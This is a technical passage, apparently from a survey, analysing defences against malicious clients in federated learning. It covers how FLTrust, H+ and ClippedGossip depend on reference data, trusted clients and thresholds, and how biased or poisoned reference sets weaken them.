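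The model already fits reference data retained from the central training stage. Once the fit is close, the reference gradient becomes short and noisy, and FLTrust shrinks every client's update to the same length. This problem may not have appeared in the experiment because the server and clients trained with Adam, an optimiser whose step length depends little on the size of the gradient. An operator who uses ordinary gradient descent should hold some examples back from central training and use those as the reference set.

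### Data from selected clients

In the Zeno++ paper, Xie and colleagues suggest that a group of trusted clients could upload some of their data, with noise added to protect privacy. These would be real examples from the right population. But federated learning was meant to spare clients from uploading their data, and the noise can distort the reference data in ways that collecting more examples doesn't fix.

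Suppose a model predicts $y$ from a single input $x$, and clients add independent noise to $x$ before uploading it. If $x$ has variance $s^2$ and the noise has variance $\tau^2$, the slope that best fits the noisy data is the true slope multiplied by

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \tau^2} .$$

Noise as large as the natural variation in $x$ halves the slope, however many examples the clients upload. Ma, Yang and Jiao (2025), in *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning*, add noise to clients' training data for the same purpose and warn that large amounts significantly reduce accuracy. They also consider a root dataset difficult to obtain in large distributed systems.

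The proposal assumes that the operator can identify some honest clients, which is a limited form of the benign-update oracle. The operator may then not need those clients' data, because it could use the average of their updates as the reference update. Using their updates suits a consortium in which one well-audited hospital takes part in every round. It suits phones less well, because a given phone may take part only once, whereas uploaded data remain available. An open call for volunteers doesn't provide trusted clients, since attackers can volunteer too.

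Secure hardware could reduce the conflict with privacy. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read. Selected clients could send it encrypted examples, and it would release only the reference update. The clients would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the code running on the chip, and the server still couldn't tell from the hardware whether the clients had sent honest data. Zhang and colleagues expect such hardware to play a larger role at Gboard for features based on generative AI, but they don't propose it for reference data.

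### Paying someone else to judge the updates

*FL-OA* relies on a third-party auditor that already holds suitable reference data. In each round, the server forwards every client's update to the auditor. The auditor trains on its reference data, scores the updates much as FLTrust does, and returns the scores along with rescaled updates. The server never receives the reference data, which helps if the auditor is, for example, a medical registry that may legally hold patient records but not share them.

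The auditor can exclude any client by giving it a score of zero, and the server can't check the score without the data. *FL-OA* assumes that regulation and concern for its reputation will keep the auditor honest. The auditor also sees every individual update, and updates can reveal private information, so clients have to trust a second organisation as well as the server. In one experiment, Perifanis and Pavlidis recovered the labels of all five private sketches behind a single update.

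*FL-OA* reports 62.97% accuracy, compared with 34.40% for FLTrust, on strongly non-IID data from CIFAR-10 with half of the clients sending random noise. But it also changes how clients train, and with IID data and no attack, its accuracy on the harder CIFAR-100 was 55.50%, compared with 38.06% for FLTrust. The paper acknowledges that these accuracies can't be used directly to compare the defences.

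The experiments also don't test the effect of outsourcing, because the same data and formula give the same scores whichever organisation calculates them. The auditor's data came from the clients' own dataset (382 images in one case, 79% of them from a single class), so the experiments don't show that a real third party would have data that match the clients'.

### Synthetic examples

A generative model can produce reference examples in whatever mix of classes an operator wants, without using anyone's private data. Google already uses synthetic text for a related purpose, to pretrain the Gboard models that later train on users' phones. According to thenote.app's *Synthetic and federated*, a summary of a Google post, language models trained on public data generate this text to imitate what people type, and using it significantly improved accuracy.

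Good pretraining data don't necessarily make good reference data. Pretraining helps if it gives the model a better start, and later training can correct its mistakes. A reference set has to give the right update direction until training ends, even after the model has learned most of what it can from the synthetic text. Google still trains on phones after pretraining, which suggests that real typing contains something the synthetic text lacks. A synthetic reference set may give a low score to an update that would help the model learn what is missing.

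The operator must also trust the generator. If its developer or someone who tampered with its training data has introduced a false association, the reference examples may repeat that association. An attacker with access to the same generator can also produce a similar set and use it to estimate the reference update.

### What a few bad examples can do

The experiments above treat the reference data as clean. This was a strong assumption for the sketches, which came from players of a public online game. Bad examples can get into other sources just as easily. One disgruntled employee might write a large share of a 100-example set, and an attacker can post images on websites where the operator is likely to collect data. Even if every labeller is honest, a 1% error rate gives a set of 100 labels about a 63% chance of containing at least one error.

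Since the experiments don't measure the damage, some simple calculations have to serve as a guide. Suppose the model can't tell the 100 reference examples apart, 99 of them have the right label, and the model gives that label a probability of $p$. Under the usual logarithmic loss, each correct example pulls the model towards the right label with strength $1-p$, and the wrong one pulls against it with strength $p$. The two sides balance when

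$$99(1-p) = p, \quad \text{or} \quad p = 0.99 .$$

Above that point, the reference update points against honest updates that would make the model more confident. With 5% of labels wrong, the point is $p = 0.95$. Scattered errors therefore limit the model's confidence but rarely change its answers. Changing an answer would take wrong labels on more than half of the examples of some kind, which is only a few examples if the kind is rare. If only two of the 100 examples show green cars, an insider who relabels both changes everything the reference set contains about green cars.

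Insiders are most dangerous when they work with malicious clients. Suppose a model has two parameters, the first for the main task and the second for a backdoor. The clean reference update is (1, 0), an honest client sends (1, 0), and a malicious client sends (0.2, 1). FLTrust gives the malicious client 16% of the weight, and the combined update moves the backdoor parameter by 0.16. If an insider adds marked examples to the reference data that change the reference update to (1, 0.5), the malicious client's weight rises to 41% and the backdoor parameter moves by 0.45.

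If both clients were honest in this example, the insider would achieve nothing, because FLTrust leaves the reference update out of the average. Cao and Lai's filter includes it, so an insider can plant the backdoor without help from clients. Perifanis and Pavlidis's version of FLTrust also applies the reference update directly, but only if every client scores zero.

If an attacker poisoned the central training stage, the model already contains a backdoor when federated learning starts, and reference data retained from that stage may include the examples that put it there. Honest clients then get lower scores for updates that would remove the backdoor.

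### Data that go out of date

Clean reference data can become outdated. According to Google's help page, federated learning helps Gboard learn new words and phrases, but a set of sentences collected last year contains none that first appeared this year.

A one-parameter model shows what can happen when reference data go out of date. Suppose that when the operator collected the reference data, the best value was 0 for both those data and the clients, and that training has brought the model to 0. The clients' best value then moves to 0.3, but the reference gradient at 0 is still zero. Cao and Lai's filter therefore rejects every honest client, and FLTrust scales every update to zero. Under either method, the model stays at 0 even if all the clients are honest and their updates all point toward 0.3. Zeno would still move the model, because it always averages a fixed number of updates, but it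 would rank a client that sent a zero update above the honest ones.

The reference loss stays at its minimum throughout, so it gives no warning. Honest clients' scores fall visibly, but an operator would also see scores fall if more clients turned malicious. Replacing the data on a schedule is therefore safer than waiting for a sign. Google's 18-month limit on voice recordings would require such a schedule for any reference set built from them. Each replacement means paying for labelling and risking contamination again.

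### What checks can show

A reference set of 100 or 200 examples is small enough that people can and should inspect all of it. Spot checks are much weaker. If an insider has planted two bad examples among 100, someone who inspects 20 at random will miss both about 64% of the time.

Having two people label each example separately takes little effort and can catch accidental errors. Suppose each person mislabels 5% of examples in a ten-class task, and their errors are independent and equally likely to be any of the nine wrong classes. They will disagree on about ten of 100 examples, which a third person can settle, and the chance that they agree on a wrong label for even one of the 100 is less than 3%. The calculation does not hold if both find the same images confusing, as two pathologists may.

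Inspection only catches errors that people can see. Anyone can spot a 7 labelled as a 1, but a fabricated loan record may look normal. In next-word prediction, almost no label can be called wrong, because any word might be what somebody typed. For data like these, the operator has to rely on records of where each example came from and who has handled it. A digital fingerprint of the file can prove that nobody has changed it since the fingerprint was taken, but the data may already have been bad by then.

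Software can flag examples on which the current model has an unusually high loss. This check finds many labelling errors, but it also flags correct examples that are unusual. Perifanis and Pavlidis deliberately gave their clients the sketches with the highest loss and treated them as legitimate data. The check also misses poisoned examples that the model has already learned, because their loss is low.

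A better safeguard against insiders is to have two teams build separate reference sets from different sources. During training, the server can compute a reference update from each set and compare the two updates. If they differ by much more than their sampling noise, at least one set has a problem. If they agree, a single insider is unlikely to have corrupted the result, although both sets could still share an error or be equally out of date.

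## Checking that the reference data represent the clients

Even error-free reference data can give the server a misleading update. The operator may have too few examples, so that the update depends heavily on which ones it happened to collect. Or the reference data may contain different kinds of examples in different proportions from the clients' data.

Suppose the server computes its gradient $g_0$ from $N$ examples drawn independently from some source. Let $m$ be the average gradient over the clients' data, $m_0$ the average over the source, and $V$ the total variance of one example's gradient. Then

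$$\mathbb{E}\|g_0 - m\|^2 = \frac{V}{N} + \|m_0 - m\|^2 .$$

The first term is the error from having too few examples, and the second is the error from a wrong mixture. Quadrupling the number of examples cuts the first to a quarter and leaves the second unchanged. If the source is perfect ($m_0 = m$) and $V$ is 100 times $\|m\|^2$, the cosine between $g_0$ and $m$ is typically about 0.45 with 25 examples, 0.71 with 100 and 0.89 with 400. As the model improves, $m$ gets shorter but $V$ may not decrease, so a set that is large enough at the start can be too small later.

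The right mixture of reference data depends on what the model is for. *Beyond Non-IID* (2026) studies systems in which the clients' combined data differ from the data the operator wants the model to handle. It uses a small proxy set to estimate how useful each client is for that purpose, and finds that this usefulness varies significantly from round to round. In such systems, the operator should match the reference data to the purpose, and a low score for an unusual client may be correct. If the model is meant to serve all the clients, the reference data have to match their combined data.

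### How many examples are enough

Cao and colleagues varied the size of FLTrust's reference set from 50 to 500 examples on non-IID MNIST. With 100 examples, the error under attack was about the same as with plain averaging and no attack, and larger sets reduced it only slightly. One likely reason is that the server draws a batch of only 32 reference examples in each round. A larger set therefore adds variety over many rounds but doesn't make any single reference update less noisy.

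MNIST is also an easy case because its ten classes are almost equally common, so a random sample of 100 examples includes about ten of each. If a class makes up 1% of the clients' data, a random sample of 100 will miss it 37% of the time. The operator would need about 300 examples for a 95% chance of including at least one from that class.

*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested FLTrust with a reference set of only 0.01% of the data. For MNIST, that is six or seven images, too few to cover all ten digits. FLTrust reached 26.2% accuracy on IID data, while the median reached 75.7% without any reference data. However, 90% of the clients were malicious and used seven kinds of attack at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the failure was due to the small reference set.

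### FLTrust with a biased reference set

To test the mixture, Cao and colleagues kept the set at 100 examples and drew a growing share of them, which they call the bias probability, from one class. The rest came evenly from the other classes. In each cell of the table, the first number is the error rate without an attack and the second is the highest error rate under the four untargeted attacks described earlier.

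| Task | Unbiased | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.05 / 0.89 | 0.05 / 0.90 | 0.34 / 0.90 |
| MNIST, non-IID | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.16 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.18 / 0.27 | 0.21 / 0.68 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
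| Smartphone activity | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.07 / 0.48 | 0.48 / 0.48 |
| CH-MNIST | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.13 / 0.89 | 0.13 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.89 |

FLTrust tolerated a bias of 0.4 fairly well, but as the bias grew, it often stopped protecting against attacks before its accuracy without an attack fell much. On CIFAR-10 at a bias of 0.6, the error was only 0.21 without an attack but 0.68 under the attack designed for FLTrust, so an operator who tested the system only with honest clients would have seen little wrong.

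At a bias of 0.8, the defence had a CIFAR-10 error of 0.90 even without an attack, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Plain averaging had an error of 0.16 on the same task, so an operator facing no attack would have done far better without the defence.

The danger at lower levels of bias may be greater than the table shows. On IID MNIST at a bias of 0.6, the attack designed for Krum raised the error to 0.89, while the one designed for FLTrust raised it to only 0.12. This is another sign that the attack designed for FLTrust was weak.

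The test also changes size and mixture together. At a bias of 0.8, the other nine classes share 20 examples, or about two each. With 1,000 examples and the same bias, they would have about 22 each, and FLTrust might do much better. A result in *FL-OA* hints at this. With a skewed set of 382 CIFAR-10 images at about the same bias, FLTrust still reached 74.0% accuracy without an attack in the corresponding setting. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including the network and the clients' data, so the larger set may not fully explain the result.

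### Other tests of mismatched reference data

*XFED* repeated the bias test on Purchase, a dataset of customer transactions with 100 classes. In the attack, 20% of clients altered their updates without coordinating.

| Bias probability | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.9% | 65.1% |
| 0.3 | 71.5% | 61.6% |
| 0.5 | 68.5% | 58.3% |
| 0.7 | 61.9% | 47.1% |
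| 0.9 | 60.2% | 43.1% |

Accuracy fell gradually, and the attack did more damage as the bias grew. It lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points at the lowest bias and 17 at the highest.

*XFED* treats 0.1 as unbiased, but with 100 classes the unbiased value is 0.01. At 0.1, one class supplies ten of the 100 examples. The other 90 can't cover the remaining 99 classes, and if the server draws them at random, they will miss about 40. FLTrust's accuracy was still within a point of plain averaging's 74.8%, so missing classes are evidently not always a serious problem. Part of the explanation is how the data are divided among clients.

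*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* removed three classes from the reference data and left the clients' data unchanged. Its method lost accuracy but still did better than FLTrust did with complete reference data. The method pulls each update towards the reference direction and never drops one, so it keeps some information from clients that FLTrust would exclude. The dataset for this test is CIFAR-100 in the text but CIFAR-10 in the figure's caption, so the missing classes could be 3% or 30% of the total.

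In *FL-OA*, the skew of the reference set and the skew of the clients' data increased together. With 10% of clients sending random noise, FLTrust's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.1% on IID data, 69.3% with mild skew and 51.7% with strong skew. *FL-OA* attributes this drop to the mismatch between the reference set and the clients' data. But the accuracy of Krum, which uses no reference data, fell by almost the same amount, from 75.7% to 68.3% and then 50.8%. The skew among the clients could therefore account for most of the drop.

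*FL-OA* also describes its skewed reference sets as statistically consistent with the clients' data, but this is true only in the sense that the same random procedure produced both. A reference set drawn mostly from one class resembles the data of a single skewed client, not the combined data of 100 clients.

### Which clients lose influence

Honest clients that hold only a few classes produce gradients that point in "legitimately different directions", as *SpectralKrum* (2025) puts it. If the reference data contain few examples of those classes, FLTrust will give such clients little or no weight.

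This effect can be strong. Suppose, as a simple model, that ten clients each hold a different class, and that the updates for the ten classes are perpendicular and equally long. If class $c$ makes up a share $q_c$ of the reference data, FLTrust gives the client with that class a share $q_c$ of the total weight. At a bias of 0.8, one client gets 80% of the weight and each of the others gets about 2%. The combined update then weights the classes as they are weighted in the reference data, regardless of the clients' own mixture.

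In a real classifier the effect can be harsher, because making one label more likely makes the others less likely. Consider only the output offsets, the parameters that raise or lower each label's probability whatever the input. If an untrained model gives each of ten labels a probability of 10%, the inner product between the reference update and the update of a client with only class $c$ is proportional to

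$$q_c - 0.1 .$$

If FLTrust scored clients on these parameters alone, it would exclude every client whose class makes up less than 10% of the reference data. The other parameters also affect the score, so the cutoff in a full network is less strict. But the calculation suggests how a biased reference set could lead a model to predict the same class for every input, which would produce an error of exactly 0.90 on a balanced ten-class test.

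With IID data, every client's update reflects all the classes, so there are no clients with only rare classes for the server to exclude. This fits the results on MNIST, where a bias of 1.0 without an attack gave an error of 0.34 with IID clients and 0.80 with non-IID clients. It may also explain the gradual decline on Purchase, since *XFED* used IID data by default.

These studies report accuracy over the whole test set, which can hide harm to a minority. If 5% of patients belong to a group whose error rate rises from 10% to 60%, the overall error rises by only 2.5 percentage points, about the same as the difference in overall error between a bias of 0.1 and 0.3 on Purchase. An operator should therefore measure accuracy separately for each class and, where possible, for each client.

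Overall accuracy can even improve when the server excludes honest clients. Under strong skew, with no attack and only honest devices, *FL-OA* did better than the same training method with plain averaging. The paper attributes this to its audit, which removed devices whose updates deviated from the majority. It doesn't report how well the model worked on the removed devices' data.

There is also direct evidence that filtering with reference data can reduce accuracy. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026; a different Mai from RFLPA's first author) tested a filter that rejects any update more than 90° from the server's, using reference data from a different source than the clients' data. Without an attack, the filter lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.8% to 69.3% when the clients' data were moderately skewed, and from 71.4%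 to 61.9% when they were strongly skewed. With the same reference data, the filter therefore reduced accuracy more when the clients differed more from one another.

### Training on the server's data as well

The main purpose of that paper was to show that small, mismatched reference data can still be useful if the server also trains on them. FLTrust uses its reference update only to judge and rescale the clients' updates. In the method of Mai and colleagues, the reference data also change the model directly. In each round, the server does the following:

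1. It filters the clients' updates, either by angle or by an estimate of how much each one lowers the reference loss. The loss-based filter, adapted from Zeno++, always removes the worst-scoring half.
2. It computes the geometric median of the remaining updates, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them.
3. It shortens the result if it exceeds a fixed length.
4. It trains the resulting model on the reference data for several steps, with a small weight $\gamma$ on the reference loss.

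The server had 900 reference examples for each task. For CIFAR-10, they were photographs from the STL-10 dataset, with 100 in each of nine matching classes and none for the frog class. For EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits, they were computer-generated characters in a cursive font, rotated and resized. A model trained on the server's examples alone reached only about 22% accuracy on either task.

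Half of the malicious clients used wrong labels and the other half reversed their updates. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with moderately skewed clients, and $\gamma$ is 0.1 where the server trains on its own data.

| Server trains on its data | Filter | No malicious clients | 30% malicious | 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.8% | 66.1% | 9.0% |
| No | Angle | 69.3% | 43.2% | 13.1% |
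| No | Loss | 71.7% | 56.6% | 9.9% |
| Yes | None | 73.5% | 65.5% | 9.9% |
| Yes | Angle | 72.0% | 66.8% | 12.4% |
| Yes | Loss | 71.5% | 69.9% | 52.9% |

Using the mismatched data only as a filter was worse than not using them at all when 30% of clients were malicious. Training on them without a filter didn't help either. Training on them and also filtering by loss was better than the unfiltered geometric median at 30% and was the only version that still worked at 60%.

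The filter's arithmetic partly explains this. The server drew 20 clients per round, so with 60% malicious it typically received 12 malicious updates. A perfect filter would remove ten of them, leaving two among the remaining ten updates, which the geometric median can handle. But about one round in eight would contain 15 or more malicious clients, and then even a perfect filter couldn't restore an honest majority. In those rounds, the length limit and the training on reference data have to limit the damage.

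Mai and colleagues suggest that the server's data can help as long as they differ from the clients' combined data by less than the clients differ from one another. They leave a theoretical guarantee to future work. One of their results suggests that $\gamma$ is harder to tune than they claim. On moderately skewed EMNIST data with 60% malicious clients, accuracy was 20.7% at $\gamma = 0.05$ and 74.7% at $\gamma = 0.1$.

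These results don't contradict the bias tests, because the mismatch was of a different kind. The server's data had no frog images, but it had equal numbers of examples from every other class, rather than 80% from one. It differed from the clients' data mainly in appearance. The attackers also didn't adapt to the defence. The evidence supports using synthetic or second-hand examples if their labels are balanced and the server trains on them as well as filtering with them, but it doesn't support using a badly skewed set.

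*FedGuard* also avoids the need for a match, by sending the server's few reference images to all clients and requiring them to include the images in their training. The server then checks whether each client's model is as confident on the images as a model trained honestly on them. With 90% of clients malicious, Jiang and colleagues report 92.9% accuracy on strongly non-IID MNIST. But attackers receive the images too, and none of the seven attacks tested was designed to pass the check.

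### Checking the fit before training

An operator who can't see the clients' data can ask for summaries of them. The most useful is the share of each label among a client's examples, or of broader categories such as age group or type of scanner if the labels themselves are too sensitive. If $p_c$ is the average share of class $c$ among the clients and $q_c$ is its share of the reference data, a simple measure of the mismatch is

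$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_c - q_c| ,$$

which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the two have no class in common. For the ten-class tasks of Cao and colleagues, $D$ is the bias probability minus 0.1. FLTrust therefore coped with $D = 0.3$, while at $D = 0.5$ at least one attack succeeded on three of the four tasks. These values are only a rough guide for other systems.

Malicious clients can lie about their data. If the server averages the reported class shares with equal weight for each client and 20% of clients are malicious, those clients can shift $D$ by up to 0.2. A measured value of 0.3 could then correspond to a true value anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. Adding up raw counts is much riskier, because one client could claim a million examples. Taking the median share of each class doesn't work with strongly non-IID data. If each of ten clients holds a different class, the median share of every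 class is zero.

The operator should therefore compare the reports with outside evidence, such as hospital admission statistics, before changing the reference data to match them. Otherwise attackers could use false reports to create the bias that makes FLTrust fail. An honest report doesn't guarantee that the client will send honest updates.

If the operator has good estimates of the clients' class shares, it can correct the mixture by giving each reference example a weight of $p_c/q_c$. At a bias of 0.8 with ten equally common classes, each example of the favoured class gets a weight of 0.125 and every other example gets 4.5. The usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, then gives about 25 for the 100 examples. Reweighting therefore corrects the mixture but reduces the effective sample size, which the operator can make up for by adding more examples. It can't correct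 for a class that is missing from the reference data.

Label shares don't measure differences in appearance. To check for those, the operator can train a model on the reference data alone, send it to the clients and ask them to report its accuracy on each class. Much lower accuracy on the clients' data than on held-out reference examples indicates a mismatch. The 22% accuracy in the experiments of Mai and colleagues would have clearly indicated one.

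Malicious clients can report false accuracies too. If most clients are honest, the median reported accuracy stays within the range of the honest reports. But operators most need reference data when there is no honest majority, and the reports may then be worthless. In that case, the only dependable checks are outside evidence and tests on data from a few clients that the operator has vetted independently.

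### Warning signs during training

Before relying on a defence, the operator can run it for some rounds without letting its scores affect the model. If vetted clients often score zero, the reference data probably don't represent them. Once the defence is active, the operator should record how many clients score zero in each round and whether they are the same ones. A high number may mean unrepresentative reference data or many attackers. If the low-scoring clients are all hospitals that treat children, for instance, missing paediatric data are a likely cause.

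Average scores are less informative, because an average can stay positive while a minority of clients scores zero in every round. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* found that a weighted average of the cosines between honest updates and the reference direction stayed positive throughout training on CIFAR-100. In a real system, the operator also can't restrict the average to honest clients.

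Training that suddenly stalls is another sign. In some EMNIST runs by Mai and colleagues, training on the reference data moved the model to a point where the angle filter rejected all the clients' updates, and learning stopped. With moderately skewed clients and no attack, accuracy ended at 61.1% for $\gamma = 1$, compared with 85.5% without the filter. The loss-based filter avoided this problem because it always accepts half of the updates.

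The model's predictions can also reveal a biased reference set. If a diagnosis makes up 10% of the clients' cases but the model predicts it for 40% of patients, the operator should check whether the reference data contain too many cases of it.

Finally, the operator can test how much the scores depend on particular examples by removing one class at a time from the reference set, recomputing the reference update and scoring the same client updates again. If removing a class that has only two examples drops a client's score to zero, that client's influence on the model depends on those two examples, and the operator should collect more of that class.

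## Replacing knowledge of who is honest, with and without a central server

An operator without suitable reference data may still know something about the clients, such as roughly how many are malicious or that one of them is honest. Methods that use such knowledge often assume more of it than an operator could have, so it matters how badly they perform when the assumed knowledge is wrong and whether they can use a computed quantity instead. Without a central server, each client has to judge its neighbours' models alone, but it has data it can trust, which a server usually lacks.

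### Guessing the number of malicious clients

Experiments often give Krum and the trimmed mean the exact number of malicious clients. A wrong guess affects the two rules differently.

Suppose nine clients train a model with one parameter. Six are honest and send values very close to 1. Of the three malicious clients, one sends −15 and two send −99. Krum adds up the squared distances from each value to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, where $f$ is the assumed number of malicious clients, and returns the value with the smallest total. With the correct setting, $f = 3$, it uses four neighbours, so the honest totals are almost zero and it returns an honest value. With $f = 0$ it uses seven, but each honest client has only five honest neighbours, so its total also includes two malicious values and is about $16^2 + 100^2 = 10{,}256$. The total for −15 is about $6 \times 16^2 + 84^2 = 8{,}592$, so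 Krum returns −15. The attackers can make the error as large as they like by moving their values proportionally further out. Setting $f$ to 1 or 2 would be harmless here, since Krum would still return an honest value.

A guess high enough to violate Krum's condition $n > 2f + 2$ can also break the rule, as in the earlier five-client example. With the trimmed mean, too high a guess discards honest values, which hurts accuracy when data are non-IID. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides indirect evidence of this. Its main tests had no server, and each of 20 clients combined the models of ten neighbours. The median of ten values is the average of the middle two, so it equals a trimmed mean that assumes four malicious neighbours. When each client had only three of MNIST's ten digits and nobody attacked, the worst client's error was 0.17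 with the trimmed mean, which generally removed fewer values, and 0.56 with the median.

Without a server, a client that knows the overall share of malicious clients can still misjudge the share among its neighbours. Four of the 20 clients were malicious, so a client would expect two among ten neighbours. If an honest client's ten neighbours were drawn at random from the other 19 clients, three or four of them would be malicious about a third of the time. Fang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving Krum and the trimmed mean the exact share of malicious clients among each client's neighbours.

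### A few clients known to be honest

Zuo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *H+*, describe a method in which the updates of clients known to be honest replace the reference update. In each round the server does the following:

1. It averages the trusted clients' gradients, weighted by the amount of data each client has. The result is the reference vector.
2. It picks 50 parameters at random and scores every client by how similar its values for them are to the reference, minus a penalty for unusual length.
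3. It keeps the $N$ clients with the highest scores.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 twice more with new random parameters, and averages the gradients of the clients that it kept all three times.

If the reference values are $x_1, \dots, x_r$ and the client's are $y_1, \dots, y_r$, their similarity is

$$H = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r} \frac{|x_k|}{|y_k - x_k| + |x_k|} .$$

For a single parameter with a reference value of 1, a client that sends 1 gets the maximum score of 1. Clients that send 3 or −1 each get about 0.33, while a client that sends −0.1 gets 0.48. Honest clients with unusual data can therefore rank below attackers who send small reversed updates.

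Zuo and colleagues report no separate results for known honest clients. In their closest tests, the server has clean data and uses its own gradient as the reference. With strongly skewed data from Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, H+ reached about 50% accuracy when half of the 50 clients were malicious and about 33% when 90% were. FLTrust never exceeded 20% in these tests, and Zeno++ never exceeded 17%. But on strongly skewed CIFAR-10 data, when 90% of clients sent a tenth of the honest average with its sign reversed, H+ fell to 12.9% while FLTrust and Zeno++ stayed above 40%. H+ may have failed here because small reversed values get high similarity scores.

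It's also unclear how much the reference contributed to the good results. On Tiny-ImageNet the penalty was $10\max(\ell,\, 0.1/\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the length of the client's 50 values. Lengths of 0.4 and 0.5 give penalties of 4 and 5, a difference as large as the whole range of $H$. Another test suggests that the penalty accounted for much of the good results. Without clean data, H+ takes its reference from another aggregation rule. One such rule scored 0.5%, no better than guessing, when 20% of clients sent very long reversed updates, yet H+ scored 54.2% with that rule's output as its reference.

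To rule out the penalty as the explanation, Zuo and colleagues had malicious clients send the reversed average of the honest gradients, and accuracy stayed at about 54%. But averaging cancels noise, so a reversed average is usually shorter than a single honest gradient, and the penalty may still have distinguished malicious gradients from honest ones.

H+ needs the number of honest clients as well as trusted clients, because the experiments set $N$ to exactly that number. Zuo and colleagues also tried other values with 20 honest and 30 malicious clients. By their formula, the server kept 25, 20 or 15 clients. Keeping 15 gave the lowest accuracy in all eight tests, 0.3 to 4.2 percentage points below keeping 20. Keeping 25 was better than keeping 20 in four tests and worse in the other four. H+ probably tolerates a high $N$ because a malicious client has to rank among the best clients three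 times. However, these figures are maximum accuracies, so a model could have collapsed later in training without affecting them.

With non-IID data, the choice of trusted clients matters as much as their honesty. If the trusted clients were a random sample of the honest ones, using four instead of one would halve the typical error of the reference. But an operator is more likely to trust large, well-run hospitals. Adding more of these doesn't correct for the patients they rarely see, just as a larger sample doesn't correct a bias in the server's own data.

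### Vetting the trusted clients

Zuo and colleagues don't explain how an operator would know that a client is honest. A client's good record isn't enough, because attackers can behave well at first and send malicious updates only in the last few rounds, as Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent*.

For a hospital or bank, the operator could send an inspector to find out who can change the training software and the data. The inspector could also repeat one round of training on site and check that it produces the update the client sent. A match would show that the update came from the stored data, but not that the data are genuine, so the inspector should also compare a sample of records with the originals. For phones, the operator could give devices to its own staff, but their data would probably be less typical.

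An attacker may compromise a client after the inspection. If each of three trusted clients has a 5% chance of this, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is compromised is 14%. One compromised client is enough to control an average, which H+ uses. The coordinate-wise median of the three would withstand one compromised client, which lowers the chance of an attacker controlling the result to 0.7%, but the median performs poorly when honest clients have very different data. Keeping the names of the trusted clients secret would also help, because attackers wouldn't know whom to target.

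### Gossip averaging and ClippedGossip

The third kind of oracle supplies the spread of the honest updates. ClippedGossip is a useful case because its formula shows exactly where that knowledge enters. It builds on gossip averaging, in which clients exchange models directly with their neighbours. Client $i$ trains its model on its own data for a step, receives its neighbours' models $x_j$, and replaces its own model with the weighted average

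$$x_i \leftarrow \sum_j W_{ij}\, x_j .$$

The weights add up to 1 and include one for the client's own model. If every client is honest and the network is connected, repeated averaging brings all the clients to the same model. But a malicious neighbour can shift a client's average to any value, and honest clients then pass the corrupted model on to their own neighbours.

He and colleagues limit how far each neighbour can pull. If a neighbour's model is further than $\tau_i$ from client $i$'s own, the client treats it as if it lay in the same direction at a distance of exactly $\tau_i$. A neighbour can then move the client by at most $W_{ij}\tau_i$. The proof sets the threshold to

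$$\tau_i^2 = \frac{1}{\delta_i} \sum_{j\ \text{honest}} W_{ij}\; \mathbb{E}\|x_i - x_j\|^2 ,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the total weight of the malicious neighbours.

This formula balances two kinds of error. If $S$ is the sum on the right, clipping honest neighbours causes an error of at most $S/\tau_i$, and malicious neighbours can cause an error of at most $\delta_i\tau_i$. The total of the two bounds is smallest when $\tau_i^2 = S/\delta_i$. Neither $S$ nor $\delta_i$ can be calculated without knowing which neighbours are honest.

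Suppose a client has five neighbours and gives each of them, and itself, a weight of 1/6. Four honest neighbours are at a distance of 1 and a malicious one is at a distance of 10. Then

$$\tau^2 = 6 \times \frac{4 \times 1^2}{6} = 4 ,$$

so $\tau = 2$. The client accepts the honest models unchanged and treats the malicious one as if it were at a distance of 2, which limits its pull to 0.33 instead of 1.67.

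Suppose instead that the distant neighbour is honest and one of the four nearby ones is malicious. The client receives the same five models, but the formula gives $\tau^2 = 3 + 100 = 103$, so $\tau$ is about 10.1 and the client clips nothing. Whether the client clips the distant model therefore depends on which neighbours are honest, which no client knows.

With this threshold, He and colleagues prove that training on non-IID data converges to within an error of order $\delta_{\max}\zeta^2/\gamma^2$. Here $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest malicious weight that any honest client faces, $\zeta$ measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ, and $\gamma$ measures how well the honest clients are connected, from 0 for a split network to 1 for a fully connected one. The theorem also requires $\delta_{\max}$ to be at most of order $\gamma^2$, which can be very strict. For two groups of ten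 clients joined by a single link, $\gamma$ is 0.0154, so $\gamma^2$ is about 0.0002, and a single malicious neighbour would normally have far more weight than that. Adding a second link between the groups raises $\gamma$ to 0.0286 and cuts $1/\gamma^2$ to less than a third of its previous value.

### Thresholds that a client can calculate

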